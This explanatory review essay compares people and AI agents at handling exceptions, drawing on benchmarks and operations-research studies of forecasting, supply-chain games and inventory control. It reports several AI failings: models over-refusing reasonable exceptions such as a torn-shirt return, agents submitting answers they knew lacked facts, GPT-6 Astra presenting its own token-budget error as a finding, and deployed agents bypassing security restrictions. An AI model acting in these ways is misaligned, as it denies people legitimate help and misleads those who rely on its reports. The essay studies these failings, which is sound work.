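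An earlier experiment found a clear human advantage. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, tested 517 people and five leading models on AutumnBench, a set of 43 small grid worlds. Players first explored a world for as long as they liked, with no goal or score, and could reset it whenever they wanted. The software then altered the world and set one of three tasks:

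- fill in the hidden parts of a final picture
- report the first moment at which the world stopped following its old rules
- reach a target arrangement

People did substantially better than the models, which the researchers attribute to how the models explored and updated their beliefs. The second task comes closer than anything in ARC-AGI-3 to requiring players to notice an exception. Warrier and colleagues compare it to finding that somebody has moved the knives to a different drawer. But players knew beforehand what type of task was coming, so they were already looking for a change.

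The result is also old for this field. AutumnBench appeared in October 2025, when leading models were probably about as capable as those that scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 five months later. Nobody seems to have published a rerun with models as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Warrier and Nguyen also worked on the think-aloud study, which describes agents as "rapidly closing the gap" on such interactive tests.

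### Is novelty itself still a human strength?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, called Astra's results impressive. He had long argued that AI needs explicit, symbolic models of the world, and he was pleased to see Astra build them. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the robustness of this ability "THE key question" and expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

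ARC Prize makes a similar point about its own test, in which the games are deterministic (the same action in the same situation always has the same result) and each has a fixed goal. A player can trust what the screen shows and can undo a move or restart a level. The factory's purchasing agent has none of these assurances. For example, a carrier may accept a load on Monday and refuse it on Tuesday.

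Training also complicates the comparison between people and AI. In its March paper, ARC Prize said it believed that leading models had been trained on a great deal of material from its two earlier tests. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used their numbering of colours without being told about it. The foundation made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 deliberately different from the public ones, but a developer could still generate thousands of similar games and train a model on those. Marcus complained that outsiders know little about how Astra works, and they can't rule out that such training explains its performance. If so, the games were less new to Astra than to the people in San Francisco.

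That would weaken the case that Astra can handle any kind of novelty, but it would fit Amodei's view that developers can train weaknesses away. People would then keep an advantage only in situations that developers can't imitate well enough to train on.

The claim that people are better at novelty in general is therefore hard to defend. ARC Prize designed these games to isolate that ability, and the gap between the best model and successful human players closed within about six months. Anyone who argues for a human advantage now has to say which feature of real exceptions agents can't handle, such as false information or irreversible actions. Singh and colleagues found that some agents had trouble with unannounced changes to computer tasks, but they tested models older than Astra and had no human baseline.

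Another candidate is the goal. A game's winning condition is written into its software, where the player can eventually discover it, but a goal at work may exist only in somebody's head. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted it to do. This is one writer's assessment, not a measurement, but it concerns the same model that scored 100% on the games.

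## Tests of judgement: bending a rule, asking for help, working from conflicting records

A player in ARC-AGI-3 can only obey the rules of the game. At work, when the wording of a rule conflicts with its purpose, somebody has to decide whether to follow it, make an exception or ask.

### Bending a rule

DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, gave ten short scenarios to people and language models. In one, a shirt company accepts returns only if the shirt is in its original condition. A customer wants to return a shirt that arrived torn. Of the people who read this, 72.7% would process the return, mostly because the damage wasn't the customer's fault. The models refused the vast majority of the time. OpenAI's o1 replied that the shirt "does not meet the return policy requirements".

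Each scenario had six versions, which usually differed in how far the case broke the rule. In one scenario, a friend who needs flour for a birthday cake asks the participant to pay no more than $10, and the shop's price ranges from $25 down to $10.01. At $10.01, 92.3% of people bought the flour. People also considered how far the case broke the rule. In a delivery scenario, 90.6% refused to deliver to an address 15 miles outside the delivery area, but 59.6% agreed when the address was a hundredth of a mile outside. The models mostly refused in both kinds of case.

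The human answers came from 303 people in the United States, recruited online in December 2024. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 versions, and Google's Gemini models, the most flexible group, did so in 48. The study first appeared in March 2025 and a revision added later models, but even the newest, such as Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are several generations old. The refusal rates are therefore weak evidence of how current agents would treat the torn shirt.

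DiSorbo and colleagues tested three remedies. Telling models to reason within an ethical framework changed little. A GPT-4o response used virtue ethics to justify refusing, on the grounds that paying the extra cent "could be seen as a minor breach of integrity". Asking for step-by-step moral reasoning helped slightly. The third remedy was fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a small set of examples, which contained either people's yes-or-no answers alone or their written explanations. The table shows the average distance, in percentage points, between a model's refusal rate and the human one.

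| Model | Remedy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Step-by-step reasoning | 45.3 | 40.6 |
| GPT-4o | 303 yes-or-no answers per scenario | 42.6 | 29.3 |
| GPT-4o | 50 explanations per scenario | 42.6 | 15.9 |
| GPT-4o | 50 explanations, tested on other scenarios | 42.6 | 23.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 303 yes-or-no answers per scenario | 37.4 | 16.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 303 explanations per scenario | 37.4 | 21.9 |
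| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 303 explanations, tested on other scenarios | 37.4 | 15.8 |

The comparison is a little rough because the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on only four or five of the ten scenarios. They concluded that models need to learn how people decide as well as what they decide. GPT-4o's results fit that conclusion, since it improved more with 50 explanations than with 303 answers without explanations, but Gemini did slightly better with the answers alone.

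If only fifty training examples can make a model buy the flour and handle new scenarios more flexibly, its strictness was probably a tendency left over from earlier training. A company that wanted more lenient agents could collect fifty explanations from its own staff in a day or two. DiSorbo and colleagues also checked whether the fine-tuned models had simply learned to say yes more often, and concluded that they had not.

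### Whether agreement with people is the right standard

People disagreed about both cases. More than a quarter would have refused the torn shirt, and roughly 40% would have refused to deliver a hundredth of a mile outside the delivery area. When refusal rates are compared, a model has to reproduce that split to match people. But the researchers ran most of the models at the lowest randomness setting, so a model would tend to give the same answer every time. A model that always delivered to the nearby address would agree with the majority and still be about 40 points from the human refusal rate, as would a single clerk who always delivered.

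That technicality doesn't affect the flour and shirt cases, where the models took the opposite side from a clear majority of volunteers. The majority also seems right about the purpose of the rules. A shirt company presumably wants to stop customers from returning clothes they have worn, and a friend who sets a $10 limit is unlikely to mind paying a cent more. Asking whether the person who made the rule would approve of the exception is a better test than asking what volunteers would do, though it is harder to run.

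Volunteers also don't have to live with the result. DiSorbo and colleagues note that professionals may follow policy more closely than laypeople, and that strictness may be preferable where an exception has serious legal consequences or affects many other people. Scale is another reason for caution. A clerk who accepts a torn shirt on the customer's word loses the company one shirt, but if an agent that handles every return does the same, the company in effect has a new policy, and dishonest customers will soon learn about it.

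The scenarios also don't test restraint in the cases where it matters most. An agent could match people in the shirt and flour scenarios and still bypass a security restriction to finish a task, as some deployed agents have done. The study found a large difference in leniency, but leniency is a skill only if the person can also tell which rules must hold. The study is therefore weak evidence for a human advantage, even in its own period.

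### Knowing when to ask

The volunteers and models had to answer yes or no. In practice, many people would ring the friend and ask about the extra cent, and GPT-4o did suggest telling the friend about the price. Escalation of this kind has a cost too, so an agent needs some sense of when it is worthwhile. Let p be the probability that the agent's best guess is wrong, L the loss if it is, and c the cost of interrupting somebody. Asking pays when

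p × L > c.

Suppose the factory's purchasing agent thinks there is a 10% chance the manager would object to spending $400 on a second carrier. The expected loss from guessing is $40, so a question that takes $5 of the manager's time is worth asking. For the flour, the expected loss is less than a cent, so the friend would probably prefer not to be called.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents make this choice. The researchers added three to five gaps to each of 300 tasks that leading models could usually complete, half in software engineering and half in querying databases. Some facts are missing. For example, one task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Others are ambiguous or contradictory, such as a request about northern California schools that names schools in the south. The agent can question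 a simulated colleague, which supplies the fact if the question concerns one of the gaps and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

Most of the gaps become apparent only during the work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. In the table, "gaps missed" is the share of gaps the agent never asked about, and "needless questions" is the share of its questions that weren't about a gap. The last column compares the tasks solved when the agent had all the facts with those solved when it had to ask for them. A task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

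| Model | Gaps missed | Needless questions | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Databases** | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 44.7% | 86.0% → 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.3% | 45.7% | 86.0% → 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8% | 64.4% | 88.7% → 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.8% | 45.7% | 90.7% → 39.3% |
| **Software** | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.5% | 43.5% | 67.3% → 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.0% | 47.7% | 67.3% → 1.3% |
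| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.8% | 52.5% | 84.7% → 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.4% | 73.7% | 69.1% → 9.4% |

The models made both mistakes. On software tasks, every model missed most of the gaps, and 43% to 74% of the questions it asked were needless, depending on the model. Claude asked nearly four questions on these tasks for every useful one. Needless questions affect the span of control discussed earlier, because each one takes up an expert's time just as a real exception does.

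The fall in tasks solved exaggerates the weakness, though. An agent has to resolve every gap to pass, and one with a 61% chance of spotting each of four gaps will spot all four in only about 14% of attempts. Trinh and colleagues also kept only tasks that models almost never solved by guessing. Real requests often leave out details that an agent can guess safely, and an agent that asked about all of them would be a nuisance. The count of needless questions is also harsh, because it includes sensible questions about anything that wasn't on the list.

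When OpenAI's models failed, they mostly went ahead on a wrong assumption and gave no sign of noticing that information was missing. Claude was more likely to notice. In 45% of the failures that the researchers classed as problems of "alignment", it acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. A simple rule in the harness might prevent some of these failures, for example by blocking submission when the agent has written that it lacks a fact.

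Training helped too. Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B with reinforcement learning, adding 0.3 to its reward for each question that addressed a gap and subtracting 0.1 for each that was irrelevant or repeated. A final reward depended on the share of gaps it had found. After training, the model missed fewer gaps, asked fewer needless questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, though each test set had only 30 tasks.

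Trinh and colleagues describe how an experienced engineer would handle a vague request, but they don't seem to have measured any engineers. People also fail to ask, as anyone who has received work based on a misunderstanding knows. So the benchmark shows that agents in the spring of 2026 were bad at asking, but not that people are good at it.

They go further in their conclusion and write that "there will always be a human in the loop", because some facts exist only in people's heads. This is the earlier argument about the dispatcher who knows the night guard. But in these tasks, the colleague only supplies a fact, and the agent handles the rest of the exception. A language model with a list of answers plays the colleague, and a firm that wrote down such answers could do much the same.

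Newer models may ask better questions. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra fills routine gaps from context, asks when the answer could change the outcome, and waits for a reply before consequential decisions. It can also continue other work while it waits, so asking delays it less. This is close to what the formula implies, but OpenAI is describing its own product. Mowshowitz also complains that Astra's successor misreads what users want, which suggests that newer models may not be improving in this respect.

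### Conflicting records

An agent often has all the facts it needs, but they are scattered across files that disagree. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents handle this problem. Its 100 tasks resemble the chores that people commonly give to personal assistants, which the researchers identified from over 10 million requests. A typical task comes with about 188 files, including emails, receipts, spreadsheets and saved web pages, some of which are out of date or fraudulent. The researchers published results for 12 models in November 2026 and expanded them in December to 19 models, five harnesses and 84,600 attempts.

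GPT-6 Astra had the best average, passing 62.5% of its attempts, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol with 61.4%. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 58.8% but had the highest score, 66.4%, when each model ran at its highest reasoning setting. Across all models, 42.9% of attempts passed.

In one task, the agent has to recommend a restaurant that everybody in a group can reach, afford and eat at. A saved listing shows Marlowe Bistro as open that evening, but an email confirms a private party there. Two branches of a Thai restaurant share a name, and one is too far away. The agent also has to name the files it used to settle the questions of budget and timing.

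Agents chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts (98%), but only 220 attempts passed. Another 518 failed only because the agents didn't name the required files. On this task, then, the agents almost always worked out which record to believe but often didn't show their sources. That is still a real failure, because the request asked for the sources and a person checking the answer would want them.

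It is unclear how far this holds for the other tasks, though 77 of the 100 have at least one criterion about naming sources. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported from the November release that 51% of failures involved leaving something out, and that in 87% of those cases the agent had already collected the information. So in about 44% of failures, the agent had found what it needed and then omitted it. A second agent that compared the draft with the request might catch many of these omissions cheaply, since an attempt by GPT-6.1 Sol cost about 19 cents, but someone would have to test that.

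Failures on other tasks sound more serious. In one involving a freight payment, 340 of 846 attempts (40%) failed the criterion about the payment. Koc and colleagues warn against reading this as a count of payments made, since an answer could also fail by leaving out a required step or piece of evidence. In another, 646 attempts (76%) produced a plan that didn't account for picking up a child from school. A human assistant in their first week with the family might also forget this, and is a fairer comparison for an agent that has just opened the folder than a parent, who would be very unlikely to forget.

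More than half of the criteria concern safety, such as keeping private information out of an email reply. Agents failed at least one safety criterion in 17.1% of attempts, and in 11.2% of the attempts that met every correctness criterion. The failures in the second group are awkward for the user because the work looks finished and correct.

The grading makes these figures uncertain. GPT-6.1 Sol judged 90 of the tasks, and the researchers had people regrade a sample of its decisions. On safety criteria, people upheld 81 of the 84 passes they checked but only 10 of the 17 fails. The sample is small, but it suggests that the true rate of safety failures could be well below 17.1%. Across all criteria, people rejected 16 of 80 fails and 12 of 198 passes. A single mistaken fail is enough to fail an attempt, so the reported pass rates may also be too low.

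GPT-6 Astra's results also depended less on luck than its average suggests. If it had the same 62.5% chance of passing every task, it would pass all three attempts at a task about 24% of the time and fail all three about 5% of the time. It actually passed all three in 48.8% of cases and failed all three in 24.9%. Because it consistently passed some tasks and failed others, a user could learn from experience which ones to hand over. The user could then focus on a known set of tasks instead of checking everything equally closely.

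Four people besides its author reviewed each task, but Koc and colleagues don't seem to have asked anyone to do the tasks under the same conditions. A person might not reach 62.5% either with nearly 200 unfamiliar files to work through and a single omission counting as failure.

When an agent must meet every criterion to pass a task, its pass rate also falls quickly as the number of criteria grows. An agent with an independent 94% chance of meeting each criterion would pass about 63% of tasks with seven or eight criteria but only 16% of those with 30. This may partly explain the low scores on AA-Briefcase, a test of projects that would take people several weeks and involve thousands of fragmented files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, the leading model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on just 3% of tasks. But strict grading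 can't explain why no model met even half of the criteria on 31 of the 91 tasks.

### An employer's standard

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models as agents on 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics, drafting short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received roughly the background a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no help.

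*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Epoch would still have rejected or sent back everything they produced. The 65% isn't comparable to the similar best score on ShellBench, because ShellBench counts tasks in which everything was right, while Epoch counts the share of requirements met. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested a newer group of six models in November, and none met the standard.

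The agents did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. In one open-ended task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set too low a limit on how much text the models could produce (the token budget), so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

Astra had noticed the missing answers but misdiagnosed the cause, since a model returns nothing both when it runs out of room and when it can't solve the problem. Opening a few of the failed runs would probably have shown which had happened. In the games Astra had mastered, a wrong theory soon leads to a move that doesn't work, and the player can correct it. Here the experiment finished and the conclusion looked plausible, so Astra got no sign that it was wrong. The error resembles the silent tool failures described earlier,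 except that Astra had caused the fault itself.

This is a single case, so it doesn't establish an error rate, and human researchers also mistake flaws in their equipment for discoveries. But it fits the claim that people are still needed to check agents' conclusions better than most of the evidence so far does, because a reviewer at Epoch caught the mistake. The reviewer came to the result fresh and had a rubric to apply. The case doesn't show whether another agent in that position would have caught the mistake too, which matters for whether people will continue to be employed as reviewers.

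Epoch's standard is also whether work is ready to use, not whether it matches a human baseline, and new employees often have their first drafts sent back. In at least one task, Epoch had a person do the same work. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of the house style, while a staff designer produced a clean one. The designer had presumably made many such charts for Epoch before, so the difference reflects experience as well as taste.

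Epoch removed another chart task from the test, and now partly automates that step in its daily work, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on its first try. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that agents have mastered, its average score will understate their progress, and the remaining tasks will always seem to need people. Gray and Suri's moving frontier would look like this from inside a single organisation.

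### Agents that watch over other work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often coding agents complete OpenAI researchers' tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded in October on an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take four to eight hours, the estimated rate rose from 13% to 35%.

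Success varied widely by type of work. Agents had an estimated success rate of 79% at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Monitoring a training run means watching a long automatic process and noticing when it goes wrong, which is very close to supervision. This result is nearly the reverse of the usual expectation that agents will produce the work while people watch for trouble.

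The 79% is hard to interpret without knowing how often something went wrong. If four runs in five had no fault, an agent that always reported no fault would be right 80% of the time but useless as a monitor. To compare agents with human monitors, OpenAI would need to count the faults each missed and the false alarms each raised, as HiL-Bench counts missed gaps and needless questions.

OpenAI's researchers still make the decisions that come after monitoring. In a September report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), the company wrote that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy systems". This arrangement is compatible with the capability, economic and institutional readings of the claim.

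## Operations research: human overrides of algorithms, and agents in disrupted supply chains

Companies let workers override algorithms long before AI agents existed. Software proposes a sales forecast for a shop or a box for a parcel, and a worker can change it. Firms often keep the original proposal, so researchers can compare it with the worker's version and with what then happened. Most of the agent experiments described so far don't compare people with machines in this way.

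### When an override helps

Suppose a supermarket's software forecasts that one shop will sell 100 jars of coffee next week. A planner knows from the marketing department that coffee will be half price, but the software doesn't have that information. She raises the forecast to 130 and the shop sells 140, so her override cuts the error from 40 jars to 10.

A second planner knows of no promotion, but he sees that sales rose last week and raises the forecast for an ordinary week from 100 jars to 110. If last week's rise was chance, it doesn't help predict next week's sales. Suppose the shop is equally likely to sell 80 or 120 jars in an ordinary week. The software's forecast is always off by 20 jars, while his is off by 30 half the time and by 10 the other half. Forecasters often square errors so that large misses count for more, and his override raises the average squared error from 400 to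 500.

The same planner can improve some forecasts and worsen others. Suppose there is a promotion one week in 20. Correcting for it lowers the squared error in that week from 1,600 to 100, which reduces the average weekly squared error by 75. Reacting to noise in the other 19 weeks raises that average by 95. The planner has useful information but still makes the forecasts worse overall because she overrides too often.

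Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, in the *Web Appendix to "Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs"*, give the general condition. Let ε be the algorithm's error (its forecast minus actual demand) and η the person's change to the forecast. The variance of the new error is

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2cov(ε, η),

so the change reduces the variance only if

cov(ε, η) < −½ var(η).

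A person's changes to an algorithm's forecast add noise, so they are worth making only if they offset the algorithm's errors by more than the noise they add. A person can also correct a forecast that is always too high or too low, but this requires only past results, so software can do it too.

### Sales forecasts

For *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain: a retailer, a food company, a drug company's subsidiary and a maker of cleaning products. They also interviewed the forecasters and sat in on review meetings. Staff changed 75% of the software's forecasts on average, and 91% at the food company.

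At the three companies other than the retailer, these changes lowered the average percentage error by 3.6 points. Large changes tended to improve accuracy, while small ones helped little and sometimes reduced it. Fildes and Goodwin think this is because making a large change takes courage, so forecasters do it only when they have reliable information about a coming event. They suspect that forecasters made many of the small changes to show they were doing their job. A consultant told them that review meetings change more of the forecasts discussed early, before people get tired.

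Upward changes did much worse than downward ones, and more than a third of them went in the wrong direction. If the forecasters had made only their downward changes, the error would have fallen by over 20 points. This matters for the promotion example because a planner can know about a promotion without knowing how much extra it will sell, and colleagues in sales are often too optimistic about that. At the retailer, upward changes more than doubled the error. But its staff were often estimating how much stock would prevent a shortage rather than how much customers would buy, so the measure was unfair to them.

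The size of a change is only a rough guide to whether conditions were unusual, but the pattern has partly held up. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) reported similar results from the same four companies. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Changes improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Downward changes usually helped, especially large ones. There was only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of information the software lacked, and they often seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead.

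### Merchants and packers

Forecast accuracy doesn't measure profit, and forecasters may change only forecasts that were already wrong. Field experiments deal with both problems. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes an experiment that Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha ran with an American car parts chain. The chain's software flagged slow-selling products for removal from the shelves, and its buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations. The researchers randomly chose which stores would follow the buyers' overrides and which would ignore them. The experiment lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products.

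Stores that followed the overrides made 5.77% less profit. But for products new to the market, overrides raised profit by more than 23%. The overall result was negative because most car parts are not new to the market.

The researchers' explanation is that a new part has no sales history for software to learn from, while buyers hear about the part from suppliers. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets parts through a dealer, who buys them from manufacturers such as Bosch, so the manufacturers see early demand before the chain does. In interviews, the researchers learned that buyers and suppliers talk about this demand all the time. Software can't have those conversations on its own, although a language model could email the supplier.

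Another experiment at a spare-parts chain had the opposite overall result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, merchants could change the demand forecast that an algorithm then used to decide on stock. Profits were 4.92% higher than with no human intervention. The two experiments differ in other ways, but people may do better when they supply what they know and leave the calculation to the software.

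The appendix by Kesavan and colleagues, which covers 17,476 products and 24 merchants, shows where the gain came from. On growth products, which made up only 3% of the total, the average squared error of the forecasts was 5.98 without the merchants and 2.35 with them. On established products, it was 2.26 without them and 2.25 with them, though merchants had changed the forecasts for about 80% of those products.

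The merchants also paid more attention to high-margin products. The fifth of products with the highest gross margin accounted for 97% of the total gain in profit, and the merchants' changes reduced profit among some lower-margin products. Among the high-margin products, the changes helped even with established lines, so new products don't explain all of the gain. The chain could probably have kept nearly all of the benefit by asking its merchants to review only the top fifth of products by margin.

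Packing is more routine. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* reports that workers in the warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, departed from the software's packing instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that this slowed packing. The researchers attribute some departures to workers who have information the software lacks and find a better solution, and others to workers who find the instructions too complicated to follow exactly or don't care to follow them.

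The researchers built a new algorithm that predicts when a worker is likely to switch to a larger box and changes the instructions beforehand. Alibaba then randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. Among the packages that the new one targeted, the rate of switching fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. The new algorithm took over some of the workers' decisions by learning from their past overrides, without needing data on whether they had good reasons for switching.

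### People and agents in the beer game

In the studies above, the person and the algorithm had different information, but the beer game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s, can give people and agents the same information. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, and try to keep the chain's total cost low. Each week, every player decides how much beer to order from the next company up the chain. They pay for each unit in stock and each unit they owe a customer. Orders and shipments take weeks to arrive, the players can't talk, and only the retailer sees what consumers buy.

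In the standard version, customer demand changes only once, from four units a week to eight. The retailer runs short and orders more. While the extra beer is on its way, the shelves are still empty, so the retailer orders more again. The wholesaler mistakes these repeated orders for rising demand and orders even more from the distributor. By the time all of it arrives, months later, nobody needs it. The swings in orders grow at each step up the supply chain, which researchers call the bullwhip effect. Players could largely avoid it by counting the beer they had already ordered, but they tend not to.

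*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with 12 groups of Georgia Tech students, more than 100 people, who had played under the same conditions. With no special preparation, a team of agents built on GPT-5 mini had costs 33% below the students', and one built on Qwen-3 4B, a very small open model, had costs 77% below. With a spending limit and extra information, the best team's costs were 80% below the students'. Older models had roughly double the students' costs.

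| Team of agents | Average cost (30 games) | Most expensive game | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after training on the game | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

The percentages don't agree exactly. They imply that the students' average cost was between 5,900 and 6,900, so the comparison is approximate. Students also aren't supply-chain managers, although Long and colleagues cite earlier research in which managers played about as well as students. The beer game is famous, so the models' training data probably included descriptions of its trap.

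Within those limits, the agents did better in a direct comparison on a task where a working plan stops fitting the facts. Much of their advantage probably came from restraint. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) likewise found that teams of agents produced a bullwhip effect, but their orders varied much less than those in studies of people.

The agents' weakness was inconsistency. In the most expensive of 30 games with identical customer demand, GPT-5 mini's costs were more than twice their average. Taking the most common answer from 10 or even 100 attempts at each decision didn't fix this, which suggests that the models had no settled policy for ordering stock. Reinforcement learning on simulated games helped (see the last row of the table).

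Long and colleagues also tested giving agents more information. Telling every agent what customers had bought that week lowered costs by 7% to 38%, depending on the model. Providing five weeks of sales history with an analysis of the swings lowered costs by 69% for GPT-4o mini, an older model. But the more advanced models did worse with the history than with the current week's sales alone.

### A fire and a typhoon

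*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) tested a more severe disruption than a rise in beer demand. A fire destroyed a supplier's stock and stopped its production for three of the game's 12 periods. Three small models each ran all four companies in a chain, and they filled at least 94% of customer orders in every game. A script that had each company order whatever its own customer had ordered filled 100% with or without the fire, because the chain held enough stock to cover the stoppage. The agents' chains also earned less than the scripted ones in five of the six combinations of model and condition.

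Results varied so much between games that the effect of the fire is uncertain. In one set of games with GPT-6 Luna, factory orders varied 17 times as much as customer demand without the fire and 99 times as much with it. In an earlier set, they varied 64 times as much without the fire and 60 times as much with it. Some calls to the model failed in the earlier games without the fire, and the software recorded these as decisions to order nothing. But no calls failed in either set of games with the fire, and the ratio in one of those games still went from 7 to 113 when Amar ran it again. Amar plans to have students play the same games.

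A typhoon, unlike a fire, can be forecast. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) uses a version of the beer game with a port between the factory and an importer. On day 11, all four companies learn of a 50% chance that the port will close on day 17. On day 15, an update raises the chance to 70% or lowers it to 30%. If the port closes, it stays shut for three days and then clears its backlog slowly.

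The comparison used a standard formula that sets each day's order to bring stock, including goods in transit, back to a fixed target. Demand averages four units a day, so the importer loses 12 units of supply in a three-day closure. With a 50% chance of closure, the expected loss is 6 units. The cheapest response was for the importer to add half that amount, 3 units, to its target and for the other companies to add none.

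They also simulated a human-like rule based on John Sterman's 1989 analysis of people playing the beer game. The table shows each chain's cost in normal weather and how much the warnings raised or lowered its expected cost across all outcomes.

| Who places the orders | Cost in normal weather | Change due to the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Standard formula, importer adds 3 units | 593 | −8 |
| Human-like rule, importer's target rises by 6 units | 1,284 | −6 |
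| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | +17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | +26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | +62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | +169 |

The warnings gave accurate odds of a port closure, but they still raised the average cost of every supply chain run by agents. For the two Claude models, costs rose in all ten demand patterns tested, while the increases for the OpenAI models could be due to chance. Even when the port closed, the agents' extra stock didn't save money on average.

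The agents ordered too much, and agents at too many companies stocked up. When the update raised the risk, the chain run by Opus ordered about 47 extra units before the closure, compared with 14 under a formula that covered the full expected loss. Agents at the retailer and wholesaler also stocked up, although neither company buys through the port. In the researchers' simulations with the formula, stocking up at every company depleted the importer's stock just before the importer needed it. Each agent's caution was understandable, since it couldn't see what the others were ordering.

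These results don't show that people would have done better. Without a storm, the human-like rule cost more than twice as much as the formula. Even with the warnings, Sonnet's chain cost about 1,228 on average, less than the rule cost without a storm. The rule's sensible reaction to the warnings was also programmed rather than observed in people, because Sterman's players never received any. The models ran at a low reasoning setting, and more reasoning might have changed their orders. But the result shows that the right information isn't enough if agents respond to it out of proportion.

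### Orders that never arrive

In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested how well formulas, agents and people keep one product in stock as demand changes. Their benchmark, InventoryBench, has 1,320 cases, some with invented demand and others with sales records from the clothing chain H&M. In a third of the cases, every order has a one-in-four chance of never arriving, and nobody is told when one is lost.

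This silent failure makes a standard ordering formula order too little. Suppose the target is 400 units, with 50 in stock and 300 recorded as in transit. The formula orders the remaining 50. If 200 of the units in transit have been lost, the correct order was 250. The formula also keeps counting the lost units as stock, so every later order is 200 too small until somebody writes them off.

The researchers tried four ways of combining a formula with Gemini 3 Flash, a fast, fairly cheap model. A score of 1 means meeting all demand without having any stock left over, which nobody can do in practice.

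| Method | All cases | Cases with lost orders |
|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.445 | 0.154 |
| Agent alone | 0.494 | 0.353 |
| Agent estimates demand, formula places the order | 0.501 | 0.218 |
| Formula recommends an order, agent decides | 0.538 | 0.385 |

When orders could go missing, it was best to let the agent decide, because it could work out that a shipment wasn't coming. If deliveries were reliable, the best results came from having the agent estimate demand and the formula set the order. The formula did best on its own when demand was steady, scoring 0.802 against the agent's 0.653. The agent sometimes mistook random variation for a trend, as Fildes and Goodwin's forecasters did.

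The comparison favors agents in one respect, because the formula was simple and had no way to detect lost orders. A programmer could add a rule that writes off any order more than a few weeks late, but someone would first have to think of that exception. The agent dealt with some of the losses without such a rule.

Baek and colleagues then asked 69 volunteers from their classes to manage three of the H&M products. With the formula's recommendation, people scored 0.466, compared with 0.376 for the formula alone. The agent scored 0.482 with the same recommendation, about as well as the people. When people saw the agent's proposed order and its reasons and then decided for themselves, they scored 0.534, clearly better than the agent alone. When they could only advise the agent, once every four periods, the score was 0.464, no better than the agent alone.

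People in this experiment had no private information; they saw the same product description, dates and sales figures as the agent. They improved on its decisions by raising orders when it had missed a lost shipment, or when they expected demand for blazers to rise in the autumn. Baek and colleagues conclude that people and models reason in similar ways here but make different mistakes, so each can catch some of the other's.

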